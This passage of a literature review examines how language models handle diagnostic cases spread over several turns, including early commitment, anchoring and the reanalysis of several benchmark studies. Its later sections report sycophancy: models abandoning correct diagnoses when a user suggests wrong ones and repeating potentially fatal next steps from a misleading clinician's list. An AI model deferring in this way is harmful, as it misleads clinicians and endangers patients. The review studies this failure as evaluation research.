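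These measures probably understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in eight of ten runs and one that succeeds in three of ten both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude falls only when the model almost never succeeds. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that the models could usually still solve the task in at least some runs, but a patient normally gets only one.

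With the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness, good and bad runs of split conversations still differed by about 30 points. A slight difference in an early reply can apparently change the rest of the conversation.

The models' own earlier answers also contributed to this result. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the facts and then relied on it too heavily. Restating every fact in a final message recovered only part of the lost performance, which suggests that the earlier exchange hurt performance even when all the facts were in one message.

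The two reasoning models in Laban's study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. That seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues, who found that planted arithmetic mistakes had no effect on reasoning models. But Sinha's models had all the numbers they needed at every turn, while Laban's had to answer or wait with part of the problem missing. A model that fills the gap with a guess may rely on that guess in later turns.

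For the same reason, the 39% loss probably doesn't apply to the staged cases of Rao and colleagues, where each question comes with the findings meant for it. Laban and colleagues call a task "episodic" if each turn can be judged on its own, and they argue that such tasks make models look better at conversation than they are. A conversation with a patient who mentions one symptom at a time is more like the split math problem.

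The cause of the loss is also in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse because they misread what the user wants, not because they lose any underlying ability. If so, the loss might be smaller in diagnosis, because the aim is clear from the first message even when most of the facts are missing.

### What an experiment would have to hold constant

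None of these comparisons changes only the way in which the facts arrive:

| Comparison | Facts available | Spread over turns | Earlier model messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, separate questions or in sequence | Same | Same | Different |
| Johri and colleagues, vignette or summary | Different | Same | Same |
| Johri and colleagues, summary or conversation | Same | Different | Different |
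| Ravenda and colleagues, own conversation or GLM's | Different | Similar | Different |
| Laban and colleagues, one list or split | Same | Different | Different |

The image test comes closest to isolating the model's own answers, but its differently worded instructions spoil the comparison.

A cleaner medical experiment could use three versions of each case, all with the same facts. In the first, the model gets all the facts in one prompt. In the second, the facts arrive over several turns, and the history contains only a neutral reply such as "noted" after each. In the third, the facts arrive in the same order, but the model names a diagnosis at every turn and those diagnoses stay in the history. Fang and colleagues have covered part of this design by comparing split and whole exam cases.

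The difference between the results with the single prompt and with the neutral replies would show how much worse the model does when the facts are spread over several turns. Any further loss when the model names a diagnosis at each turn would come from committing to an answer early. To find out how much of that further loss comes from wrong diagnoses, the researchers could replace only those with "noted" and run the last question again.

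## When do models commit to a diagnosis, and do they correct it as evidence arrives?

Language models that see the diagnostic question at the start of a case often answer it before they have read half of the evidence. Whether this lowers their final accuracy depends on the model. On exam cases, GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its wrong first answers and ended up as accurate as if it had not answered early, while several smaller and medical models ended up 10 to 25 points less accurate. In a study of blood-cancer cases, half of the diagnoses that were right at first no longer counted as right at the end, but much of that decline comes from a marking standard that gets stricter each round.

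### Asking the question first or last

Fang and colleagues built their test, MINT, from 1,035 multiple-choice cases, 600 of them from the same MedQA exam collection that *ASCENT* uses. A language model split each case into an average of about nine pieces, such as the patient's age, the main complaint or a set of blood results. To check the splitting, the researchers rejoined the pieces and gave them to the tested models in one prompt. Accuracy was only 0.8 points lower on average than with the original text, so the splitting lost little information.

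The 11 models then received the pieces one message at a time, in two versions. In the question-first version, the opening message contained the question and the answer options but nothing about the patient. After every message the model replied "wait", "answer" or "change", with a letter for its current answer. Its instructions were to wait if it didn't have enough information. In the question-last version, the same pieces arrived in the same order, but the question and options came only at the end. Until then the model just replied "wait".

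That "wait" serves the same purpose as the neutral "noted" in the experiment outlined earlier. The model reads the same facts over several turns in both versions, so the difference between its final answers shows roughly how much its earlier commitments harmed the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because the position of the question also changes. A model that knows the options from the start can read each finding with them in mind, but by the end of a long case the options are many messages back.

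### How early the first answer comes

Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. They give this figure while discussing a chart of GPT-5-mini's answers, so it may describe that model alone. The timing certainly varied between models. These are the results for six of them on cases with nine turns:

| Model | Average turn of first answer | First answer right | Right with the whole case at once |
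|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 82.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 40.7% | 90.7% |

Despite an instruction to wait, Med42-70B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, answered the opening message in 99.9% of cases, before it had received any information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

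Fang and colleagues report that the models that waited longer lost less accuracy on their first answer. That is almost bound to happen, because a first answer based on more of the case will usually be better. The two models that waited longest also never answered many of the cases (47% for MedGemma-27B and 22% for Claude). If those were the harder cases, leaving them out overstates both models' accuracy.

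The largest gain Fang and colleagues report has a similar problem. They write that asking the question later improves accuracy at the first commitment by up to 62.6 points. That figure is from Med42-70B on a set of 99 skin cases, where 29.3% of its first answers were right when the question came first, compared with 91.9% when it came last. But in the question-first conversations, the model's first answers were guesses made before it had any information about the patient. By the end of those conversations it was right 89.9% of the time, so guessing early lowered its final accuracy by only 2 points.

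### What the early answer costs in the end

The final answers on the 600 MedQA cases give the fairest estimate of the harm. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question last | Question first, final answer | Question first, never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
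| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 0.2 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 79.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| Med42-8B | 72.5 | 62.5 | 48.9 | 1.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 57.0 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 50.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5 | 39.0 | 29.4 | 0.3 |

GPT-5-mini's two scores differ by about one case in 600. A true loss of a point or two could go unnoticed in a sample of this size, but a large one could not. GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better when it had the question from the start. Med42-70B lost 10.7 points from having the question early, on top of the 7.3 it lost because the case arrived in pieces. On the other four sets of cases, it lost between 2 and 7 points from the early question.

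The accuracy figures leave out the cases that a model never answered. MedGemma-27B answered only half of the 600 cases, so its 76.4% can't be a share of all of them. Over all cases, it got about 38% right with the question first and 75% with the question last. Counted this way, Claude's apparent gain of 2 points becomes a loss of about 16 (73% against 89%). These models had the complete case by the last turn, and they did answer when the question came at the end, though declining to answer may be safer than confidently mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack. For GPT-5-mini and Med42-70B, unanswered cases are too rare to affect the comparison.

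Spreading the facts over several turns lowered accuracy only slightly by itself. When the question came last, accuracy was 4.1 points lower on average than when the whole case was in one prompt. GPT-5-mini scored 96.5% when its MedQA cases came in 4 turns and 95.8% when they came in 16. Laban and colleagues found a far larger loss of 39%, but their models kept proposing complete solutions during the conversation.

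But GPT-5-mini also answered prematurely in MINT and did no worse for it. The difference may come from the text that an early answer leaves in the history. MINT forbids explanations, so an early answer adds only a letter and a confidence score, whereas a premature attempt at a programming task adds a page of faulty code. The multiple-choice format also helps, because the right diagnosis is among the options from the start and a model can't overlook it.

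### Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones

Fang and colleagues report how often a wrong first answer became a right final one, and how often a right one became wrong, both as shares of all answered cases. Dividing the first figure by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the recovery rate, b in the earlier compounding formula. Dividing the second by the share that were right gives the rate at which the model lost right answers, 1 − a. The results below are for MedQA.

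| Model | Wrong to right, share of cases | Right to wrong, share of cases | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.0% | 1.7% | 85% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.9% | 3.5% | 80% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 1.7% | 80% | 2% |
| Med42-70B | 34.2% | 4.3% | 56% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 50% | 1% |
| Med42-8B | 19.7% | 9.5% | 32% | 25% |
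| OLMo-2-7B | 17.6% | 19.2% | 26% | 62% |
| MedGemma-27B | 6.4% | 3.0% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 4.5% | 22% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 16.0% | 15% | 44% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3% | 5% |

Fang and colleagues emphasize the ratio of the first column to the second, which they report as up to 10.6 for the commercial models. This ratio depends heavily on how many wrong answers there were to correct, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily show a strong ability to self-correct. Claude and GPT-5-mini have similar ratios (10.3 and 11.8), although GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its wrong first answers and Claude corrected only half. Claude waited longer before answering, so it probably made its mistakes on harder cases and had less new evidence left to correct them with.

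The recovery rates of 80% and more are a long way from *ASCENT*, where o3-mini corrected none of its 275 wrong impressions.

MedGemma-1.5-4B came closest to anchoring. It gave its first answer almost immediately, changed its answer in only 8% of cases and ended with 32% right, compared with 57% when the question came last. OLMo-2-7B also ended up worse off, but because it changed its answer in 93% of cases and lost more right answers than it gained. A low final score after an early answer is therefore not enough to identify anchoring, since frequent answer changes can also lead to a low score.

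The instructions may also have encouraged models to keep their answers. Once a model has answered, it must repeat the same letter if it replies "wait", and it must reply "change" to give a different one.

### Do laboratory results trigger an answer?

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of evidence lead a model to answer. In ten-turn versions of the exam cases, they moved the laboratory results to turn 2, turn 5 or turn 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. They conclude that laboratory results are a "strong lure".

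The sample seems to be small, since the three percentages fit 27, 5 and 3 out of 36 cases. A more serious problem is that a model can give its first answer only once. GPT-5-mini usually answers within the first few turns, so by turn 10 few cases can have been left in which the results could trigger a first answer. We would also need to know how often the model answers at turn 2 when that turn contains something other than the results. Fang and colleagues describe first answers coming later when the results come later, so some of the effect is probably real, but comparing 75% with 8% exaggerates it.

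The earlier answers were no less accurate. On the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 77% to 78% of the time wherever the results appeared, and its final answer was right 94% to 97% of the time. First-answer accuracy varied more within some specialties. When the results moved from early to late, the number of correct first answers rose from 6 to 10 in the 11 skin cases but fell from 15 to 11 in the 23 obstetrics and gynecology cases. Answering when the results arrive is not premature if they are enough to establish the diagnosis.

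The paper's abstract nevertheless says that saving such evidence for later turns prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. This number matches the gap between two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were 69.1% for its first answers with the question first and 92.4% with the question last. The results came at the very end in both cases, so the gap reflects the timing of the question, not the timing of the results. With the question first, Claude's final accuracy was higher when the results came early (80.9%) than when they came late (71.1%). These percentages appear to count unanswered cases as failures, unlike the main results, and Claude left more cases unanswered when the results came late.

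### The same models on blood-cancer cases

Three of the MINT models also took part in the blood-cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, in which models request the findings themselves and commit to a diagnosis in each of three rounds. There they seem much worse at holding on to a right answer:

| Model | Wrong first answers corrected, MedQA | The same, blood cancer | Right first answers lost, MedQA | The same, blood cancer |
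|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 3 of 8 | 2% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 5 of 8 | 1% | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 1 of 11 | 6% | 5 of 9 |

The blood-cancer cases are harder, and these figures count partly right diagnoses as wrong. But the biggest difference is that the question stays the same throughout MINT, while the blood-cancer study requires a more specific diagnosis in each round. In one case, a 35-year-old man's leukemia has returned. Gemini 3 Flash's first-round answer, "acute myeloid leukemia with monocytic differentiation", counted as correct. Its third-round answer, "relapsed acute myeloid leukemia with FLT3-ITD mutation", was better because it included the relapse and the mutation. It still earned only partial credit because it left out the leukemia's official subtype, the heart failure and a blood clot in the lung, even though the first answer hadn't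 mentioned the clot either.

In that case, 18 of the 19 models that began with the right diagnosis count as having deteriorated. In another, the answer key changes between rounds only from a suspected to a confirmed transformation of a slow leukemia into an aggressive lymphoma, and all 30 models that were right at first were still right afterward. Three of the 20 cases account for 70 of the 156 deteriorations.

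Deterioration rates for individual models range from 18% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning (2 of 11 diagnoses, 95% confidence interval about 2% to 52%) to 83% for Qwen3 Next 80B (5 of 6, about 36% to 100%). These are the two extremes among 32 models, and the overall spread is close to what chance would produce if every model had the average rate of 51%. The chi-squared statistic for the published counts is 31.9, and chance alone would give about 31. The test treats all cases as equally difficult, which they aren't, so it can't show that the models are equally good, but the figures give little reason to rank them by deterioration.

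The models do seem to differ in how often they correct a first diagnosis that was wrong or only partly right. The same test gives a statistic of 58.6 for these recovery rates, well above what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro none of nine.

### Is it anchoring?

Braitsch and colleagues describe their results as "pronounced diagnostic anchoring", though they add that models mostly stayed at their initial level of detail instead of clinging to the wrong disease. Premature closure describes this better than anchoring, because a model can fail in this way without ignoring any evidence. GPT-5-mini requested eight findings on average in the first round but only one in the third, when the genetic results became available. It couldn't have underrated the result that defines the subtype if it never saw it.

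Feedback from the grader may also have influenced the models, since some of the published reasoning refers to verdicts on earlier rounds. In one case, Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed a lymphoma-like complication of transplantation, but the patient had a rare blood cancer that can appear in the skin. The model's second-round reasoning refers to the grader marking this diagnosis partially correct, and the model kept it. GLM 4.7's reasoning also mentions feedback on its list of alternatives. If every model received such verdicts, some kept their diagnoses because the grader had approved them and others had help finding their mistakes, neither of which would happen in a clinic.

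Claude Opus 4.6 labeled errors in the written reasoning of the 17 models that revealed it in full. It found errors of any kind in 89 of 1,008 rounds (8.8%), whereas two thirds of the first diagnoses that were wrong or partly right stayed that way. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias. The written reasoning may not show what influenced an answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested.

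In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) report the clearest example of a model keeping an early impression despite contrary evidence. They turned 1,089 published case reports into dialogues that reveal text and images over about five rounds, and tested 15 models that can read images. One patient had an onychomatricoma, a benign nail tumor, but the model suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, under the nail. It continued to favor melanoma after receiving a magnified view of the nail, an MRI scan and the tissue examination, all of which supported a benign diagnosis.

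A second patient had organizing pneumonia, an inflammation of the lung. Early scans and cell samples suggested cancer, but the abnormality later shrank and a biopsy pointed away from cancer. The model still diagnosed lung cancer. Yang and colleagues classify the nail case as premature closure and the lung case as a failure to combine information, although the two mistakes look much alike. They don't report how common either type was.

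Neither case shows that the model's first answer caused the final error. Even GPT-5, the best model in the study, got only 34% of the diagnoses completely right, so a model might well have diagnosed melanoma from the complete file too.

### Why an early answer might stick

A language model writes each word to fit the text before it, so an answer it has already given makes supporting statements more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When the models judged their own false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. Since the models could reject most of these claims, they apparently made them because they had already committed to the answer.

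This snowballing happens within one reply. In a staged case, the explanation for the first diagnosis would stay in the conversation history and could have the same effect on later replies. MINT can't show whether it does, because the models it tests never write an explanation.

Sinha and colleagues propose a broader mechanism, which they call self-conditioning. Much of a model's training is predicting what comes next, and after a series of mistakes the most likely continuation may be another mistake. That would explain why larger models were no less affected by the planted errors in their running totals, since they are better at continuing a pattern. The reasoning models that were not affected didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. If this explanation is right, a wrong diagnosis should make all kinds of later errors more likely, including errors about tests and treatment,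 and not only repetitions of the same diagnosis.

Models may also simply copy their earlier answers. *Pigeonholing* planted wrong answers as if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given them, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by 37% on average on problems about shapes and by 36% on programming problems. It fell on the shape problems for all three models, including Gemini, which reasons before it answers, so reasoning doesn't always prevent the drop. In three small open models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. How reliably a small model had solved a question beforehand was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted mistakes.

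In MINT, too, a model that chooses the wrong letter at turn 2 of a ten-turn case and then waits has to repeat that letter at every later turn. Yet GPT-5-mini usually corrected itself. The obvious difference from *Pigeonholing* is that MINT supplies new evidence at each turn.

Recognizing a mistake doesn't always undo its influence. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Even when a model had explicitly judged the draft incorrect, its own attempt generally still resembled the draft in structure. The effect on accuracy varied between models. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than usual. In MINT, however, GPT-OSS-20B corrected 80% of its wrong first answers. Its trouble with the puzzles therefore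 didn't reliably predict how it would handle a diagnosis, perhaps because a full draft is more distracting than the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

None of these four studies used patient cases. *ASCENT* comes closer to a clinical test by planting impressions, which barely affected o3-mini. The fine-tuned Qwen model did badly when the impressions were too broad, possibly because it copied them.

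The clinical evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps a model correct an early wrong diagnosis. In MINT, OpenAI's three reasoning models corrected 80% to 85% of their wrong first answers, and no other model corrected more than 56%. But the OpenAI models answered earlier than Claude, so they had more evidence still to come, which makes correction easier. Yang and colleagues compared versions of the same image-reading model with and without reasoning. The largest was completely right in 9.3% of cases with reasoning and 11.2% without, but many of its errors may have come from misreading the images, which reasoning about the earlier diagnosis would not fix.

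## What happens when a patient or clinician puts a wrong idea into the conversation?

Language models sometimes give up a correct diagnosis because a patient or clinician suggests a wrong one, though how often varies widely between models. In one set of simulated arguments with a clinician, GPT-4o abandoned 97% of its correct diagnoses, while GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on abandoned about 6%. But when GPT-5 was wrong, it accepted the clinician's correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

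A user's opinion stays in the conversation history, just as the model's own answers do. In the earlier chest-pain case, a doctor might write "this looks like a heart attack to me" after the first stage. Unlike a CT result, that sentence adds no new finding, so a model that had already answered correctly has no good reason to change its answer.

### Offering one wrong diagnosis after another

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models with suggestions that carry no argument or authority. They used MedQA, questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and cases from the *JAMA* journals' quiz series, and they offered the answer options one at a time in three versions:

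- Keeping a right answer: the model chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, each later message offers another wrong answer and asks whether the model wants to stick or switch.
- Keeping a justified abstention: the right answer is missing, so the model should choose "none of the above" and go on rejecting what it is offered.
- Leaving an abstention: after the model has rejected one wrong answer, the next message offers either the right answer or another wrong one.

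These are the results for five models on the *JAMA* cases, in percent:

| Model | Right with all options at once | Kept right answer to the end | Kept abstention to the end | Left abstention for a wrong answer | Left abstention for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
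| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

GPT-5.2 lost 2 points when the options came one at a time, while Llama lost 29. On MedQA, the average loss across all 17 models was 16.4 points, which Guo and colleagues call a "conversation tax".

Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, make that average look worse than it should. Each kept about 13% of right answers on the *JAMA* cases and 6% on MedQA, and nearly the same shares of abstentions. Flipping a coin at every turn would keep 12.5% over the three turns of a four-option question and 6.3% over the four turns of a five-option question. These models were apparently choosing at random rather than giving in to suggestions, perhaps because of a problem with the answer format. Without them, the average loss on MedQA is under 8 points.

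The rules also make any unsure model likely to lose some accuracy when a question is shown in stages. Random guessing would score 25% on a four-option question shown all at once but 12.5% in stages, because every turn is another chance to choose wrongly. A single switch ends the test, so the model can't return to its earlier answer.

Models were less likely to keep an abstention than a right answer. GPT-5.2 kept "none of the above" in only half of the *JAMA* cases. On MedQA, Guo and colleagues report that moving to a conversation reduced abstentions by 32.4 points, about twice the 16.4-point drop for right answers. However, the baselines in their abstention table are identical to the models' accuracy with the right answer present, and aren't the rates at which the models abstained when they saw all the wrong options together. The table therefore can't show how much worse the conversation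 made the models at abstaining. Guo and colleagues write elsewhere that Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were near or below chance at abstaining even with all the wrong options shown together.

Guo and colleagues describe most models as tending towards "blind switching", meaning that after abstaining they accept right and wrong suggestions about equally often. But on MedQA this fits only five of the 17 models, including the three that seem to have been guessing. The other twelve accepted the right answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a wrong one, and GPT-5.2 accepted it 93.1% of the time against 4.2%. (The paper's text gives about 20% as GPT-5.2's rate of wrong switches on MedQA, but its table has that figure under the *JAMA* cases.) On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-4o accepted nearly every right suggestion but also half of the wrong ones.

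### Misleading text does more damage than a wrong opinion

In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave five models 1,273 MedQA questions and sent one follow-up message after each answer. Some follow-ups only asked the model to check its work. Others attributed a wrong answer to a senior clinician, several colleagues or an answer checker. A third kind added a few sentences of medical text without naming an answer.

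GPT-4.1 wrote the most damaging texts, following instructions to support the second most likely option with accurate medical statements that did not contradict the right answer. The last column of the table shows the results when the user presented such a text as "relevant information" they had found.

| Accuracy (%) | Before follow-up | Asked to check | Told a wrong answer | Given added text, average | Given text the user "found" |
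|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 24.4 |

The two GPT models mostly ignored a wrong opinion, but every model lost a lot of accuracy after reading the added text. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least stable. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% even after a message that contained no wrong idea and only asked it to identify and remove any assumptions. Some of its other losses may therefore have occurred because it tends to change its answer whenever it is asked to reconsider.

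Timing seems to matter too. When a biased remark came in the opening message, Claude's accuracy was still 89.3% on average. But those remarks were worded differently from the follow-ups, so the comparison isn't exact.

The added texts are a stress test and provide little evidence of how often models go wrong in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 targeted each text at the most tempting wrong option, and a patient who looks something up would rarely find text that targets it so precisely. Exam questions also tend to include details because they matter to the answer, so it is sensible for a model to treat an extra paragraph as a clue in an exam. The model might weigh the same paragraph differently in a consultation.

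### Do exam questions exaggerate the problem?

Stanwyck, Adibi and colleagues (2026) argue that boards-style benchmarks overestimate how much an earlier chat biases a language model. Their paper, *Boards-style benchmarks overestimate prior-chat bias in large language models*, reports a factorial experiment, which varies several features of a test in combination. Munnangi and Savage cite it to support testing models on realistic conversations, and add that artificial or adversarial questions in particular may inflate the effect of an earlier chat.

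The multiple-choice format alone could cause this effect. In free text, a model could answer a doctor with "still a dissection, but a heart attack is worth ruling out." In multiple choice it has to pick one letter, so a small shift in its judgment can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Another factorial experiment used written answers and found much lower rates. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, and wrote one false claim for each. They varied who the user was, what evidence the user cited, whether the claim came in the opening message or after the model's answer, and whether the system message contained the verified answer. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times per question on five open models, for a total of 1.2 million trials.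 The table shows how often the models adopted the false claim.

| Condition | Claim in opening message | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| User is a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User is a nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| User is a medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| User is a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| No source cited | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented source | 2.5% | 6.6% |
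| Several invented sources | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Verified answer in system message | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| No verified answer | 3.7% | 7.8% |

Models gave in nearly three times as often when the user challenged an answer they had already given. Access to the verified answer helped surprisingly little against these challenges. The two columns measure slightly different events, because the second counts only trials in which the first answer was right.

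Invented sources made models more likely to accept a claim made in the opening message, but less likely to accept one that challenged an answer they had already given. In the second case, more of the models' written reasoning went to checking the sources. This seems to conflict with Manczak's results, where added text did more harm than a bare opinion, but the two kinds of text differed. A citation to a nonexistent article gives a model a reason to reject the claim, whereas Manczak's texts consisted of statements that were meant to be true but implied a wrong conclusion.

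The 7% rate on these questions isn't enough to conclude that exam questions make the problem look worse than it is. GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points on exam questions when told a wrong answer, and the two experiments had no models in common. Rates in Ping's study ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the judge, to 14.1% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The question mattered even more than the model. After the model had answered, the odds of giving in were about 16 times as high on a question where models gave in easily as on an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a model that gave in easily as for an average model. MedQuAD questions are mostly about established facts about a disease, and a model may be less certain on a difficult diagnosis.

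### Reading a clinician's diagnosis first

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning, which gave 21 configurations. The prompt contained either the case alone or the case with a clinician's own diagnoses and next steps, and it told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Each model wrote a list of three to seven possible diagnoses and some next steps, 20 times per case in each condition.

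The expert version of the clinician's list came from the published discussion and included the right diagnosis. The researchers made the misleading version by deleting that diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert's list, and all 21 configurations improved. The misleading list lowered that rate by 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning dropped 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting did not drop.

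These two averages aren't evidence that good advice helps four times as much as bad advice hurts. A model can gain from the expert's list just by copying it, since the list includes the right diagnosis. The misleading list omits that diagnosis but doesn't argue against it, so a model loses the diagnosis only if it drops an idea of its own, perhaps to make room for the clinician's.

Copying was common. The share of runs in which the model and the expert shared at least three diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Lopez and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with lists that practicing clinicians had written for six other cases, and the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. A doctor who reads the model's list as a second opinion may take the agreement as confirmation, although much of it comes from the model copying the doctor's own list.

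Patients can also mislead a model. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a simulated patient's wrong self-diagnosis lowered the accuracy of six older models by 7 to 39 points.

Models also repeated misleading next steps from the clinician's list. Clinicians rated 246 of these steps by potential harm, from mild to fatal. On average, a model repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and 5% in more than half of the runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once. These at-least-once figures overstate the danger of a single conversation and include steps that the model would have proposed anyway. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its average overlap with the harmful steps was at most half a percentage point higher than without the clinician's list. GPT-4o's overlap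 rose by 34 points, so in its case the list was clearly the source.

### Yielding and holding firm

Every suggestion in Manczak's and Ping's tests is wrong, so a model that never changes its answer would pass them perfectly. Such a model would also fail to correct its answer when a doctor pointed out something it had missed. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, therefore distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, which leads to a wrong answer, from "progressive" sycophancy, which leads to a right one. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) draws on this distinction.

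Lopez and colleagues asked each model to pick a final diagnosis from its own list, using only runs in which the list contained the right one. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had picked correctly.

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis when wrong | Gave up the right diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
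| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

The last column shows how well each model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. Llama and GPT-4o hardly did so. GPT-4o gave up 78.5% of its correct diagnoses for alternatives that no expert would have considered. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and the difference between the two rates halved.

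Giving reasons for the wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 45.7% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only named the wrong disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude examines an argument critically if there is one and otherwise defers to the clinician's authority, but they didn't test this.

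Which behavior is better depends on how often the clinician is right. Suppose that in every disagreement either the clinician or the model has the right diagnosis, and let r be the share in which it is the clinician. If c is the rate at which the model accepts a correction and s the rate at which it gives up a right answer, the model ends up right in

r·c + (1 − r)(1 − s)

of the disagreements. With the rates in the table, this gives:

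| Clinician right in | GPT-4o | GPT-5, without reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of disagreements | 32% | 64% | 74% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | 40% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning does best of the three if the clinician is right in fewer than about 40% of disagreements, and GPT-4o does best if the clinician is right in more than about 79%. But GPT-4o's 81% is almost exactly the clinician's own accuracy, so the clinician would have done about as well without consulting a model.

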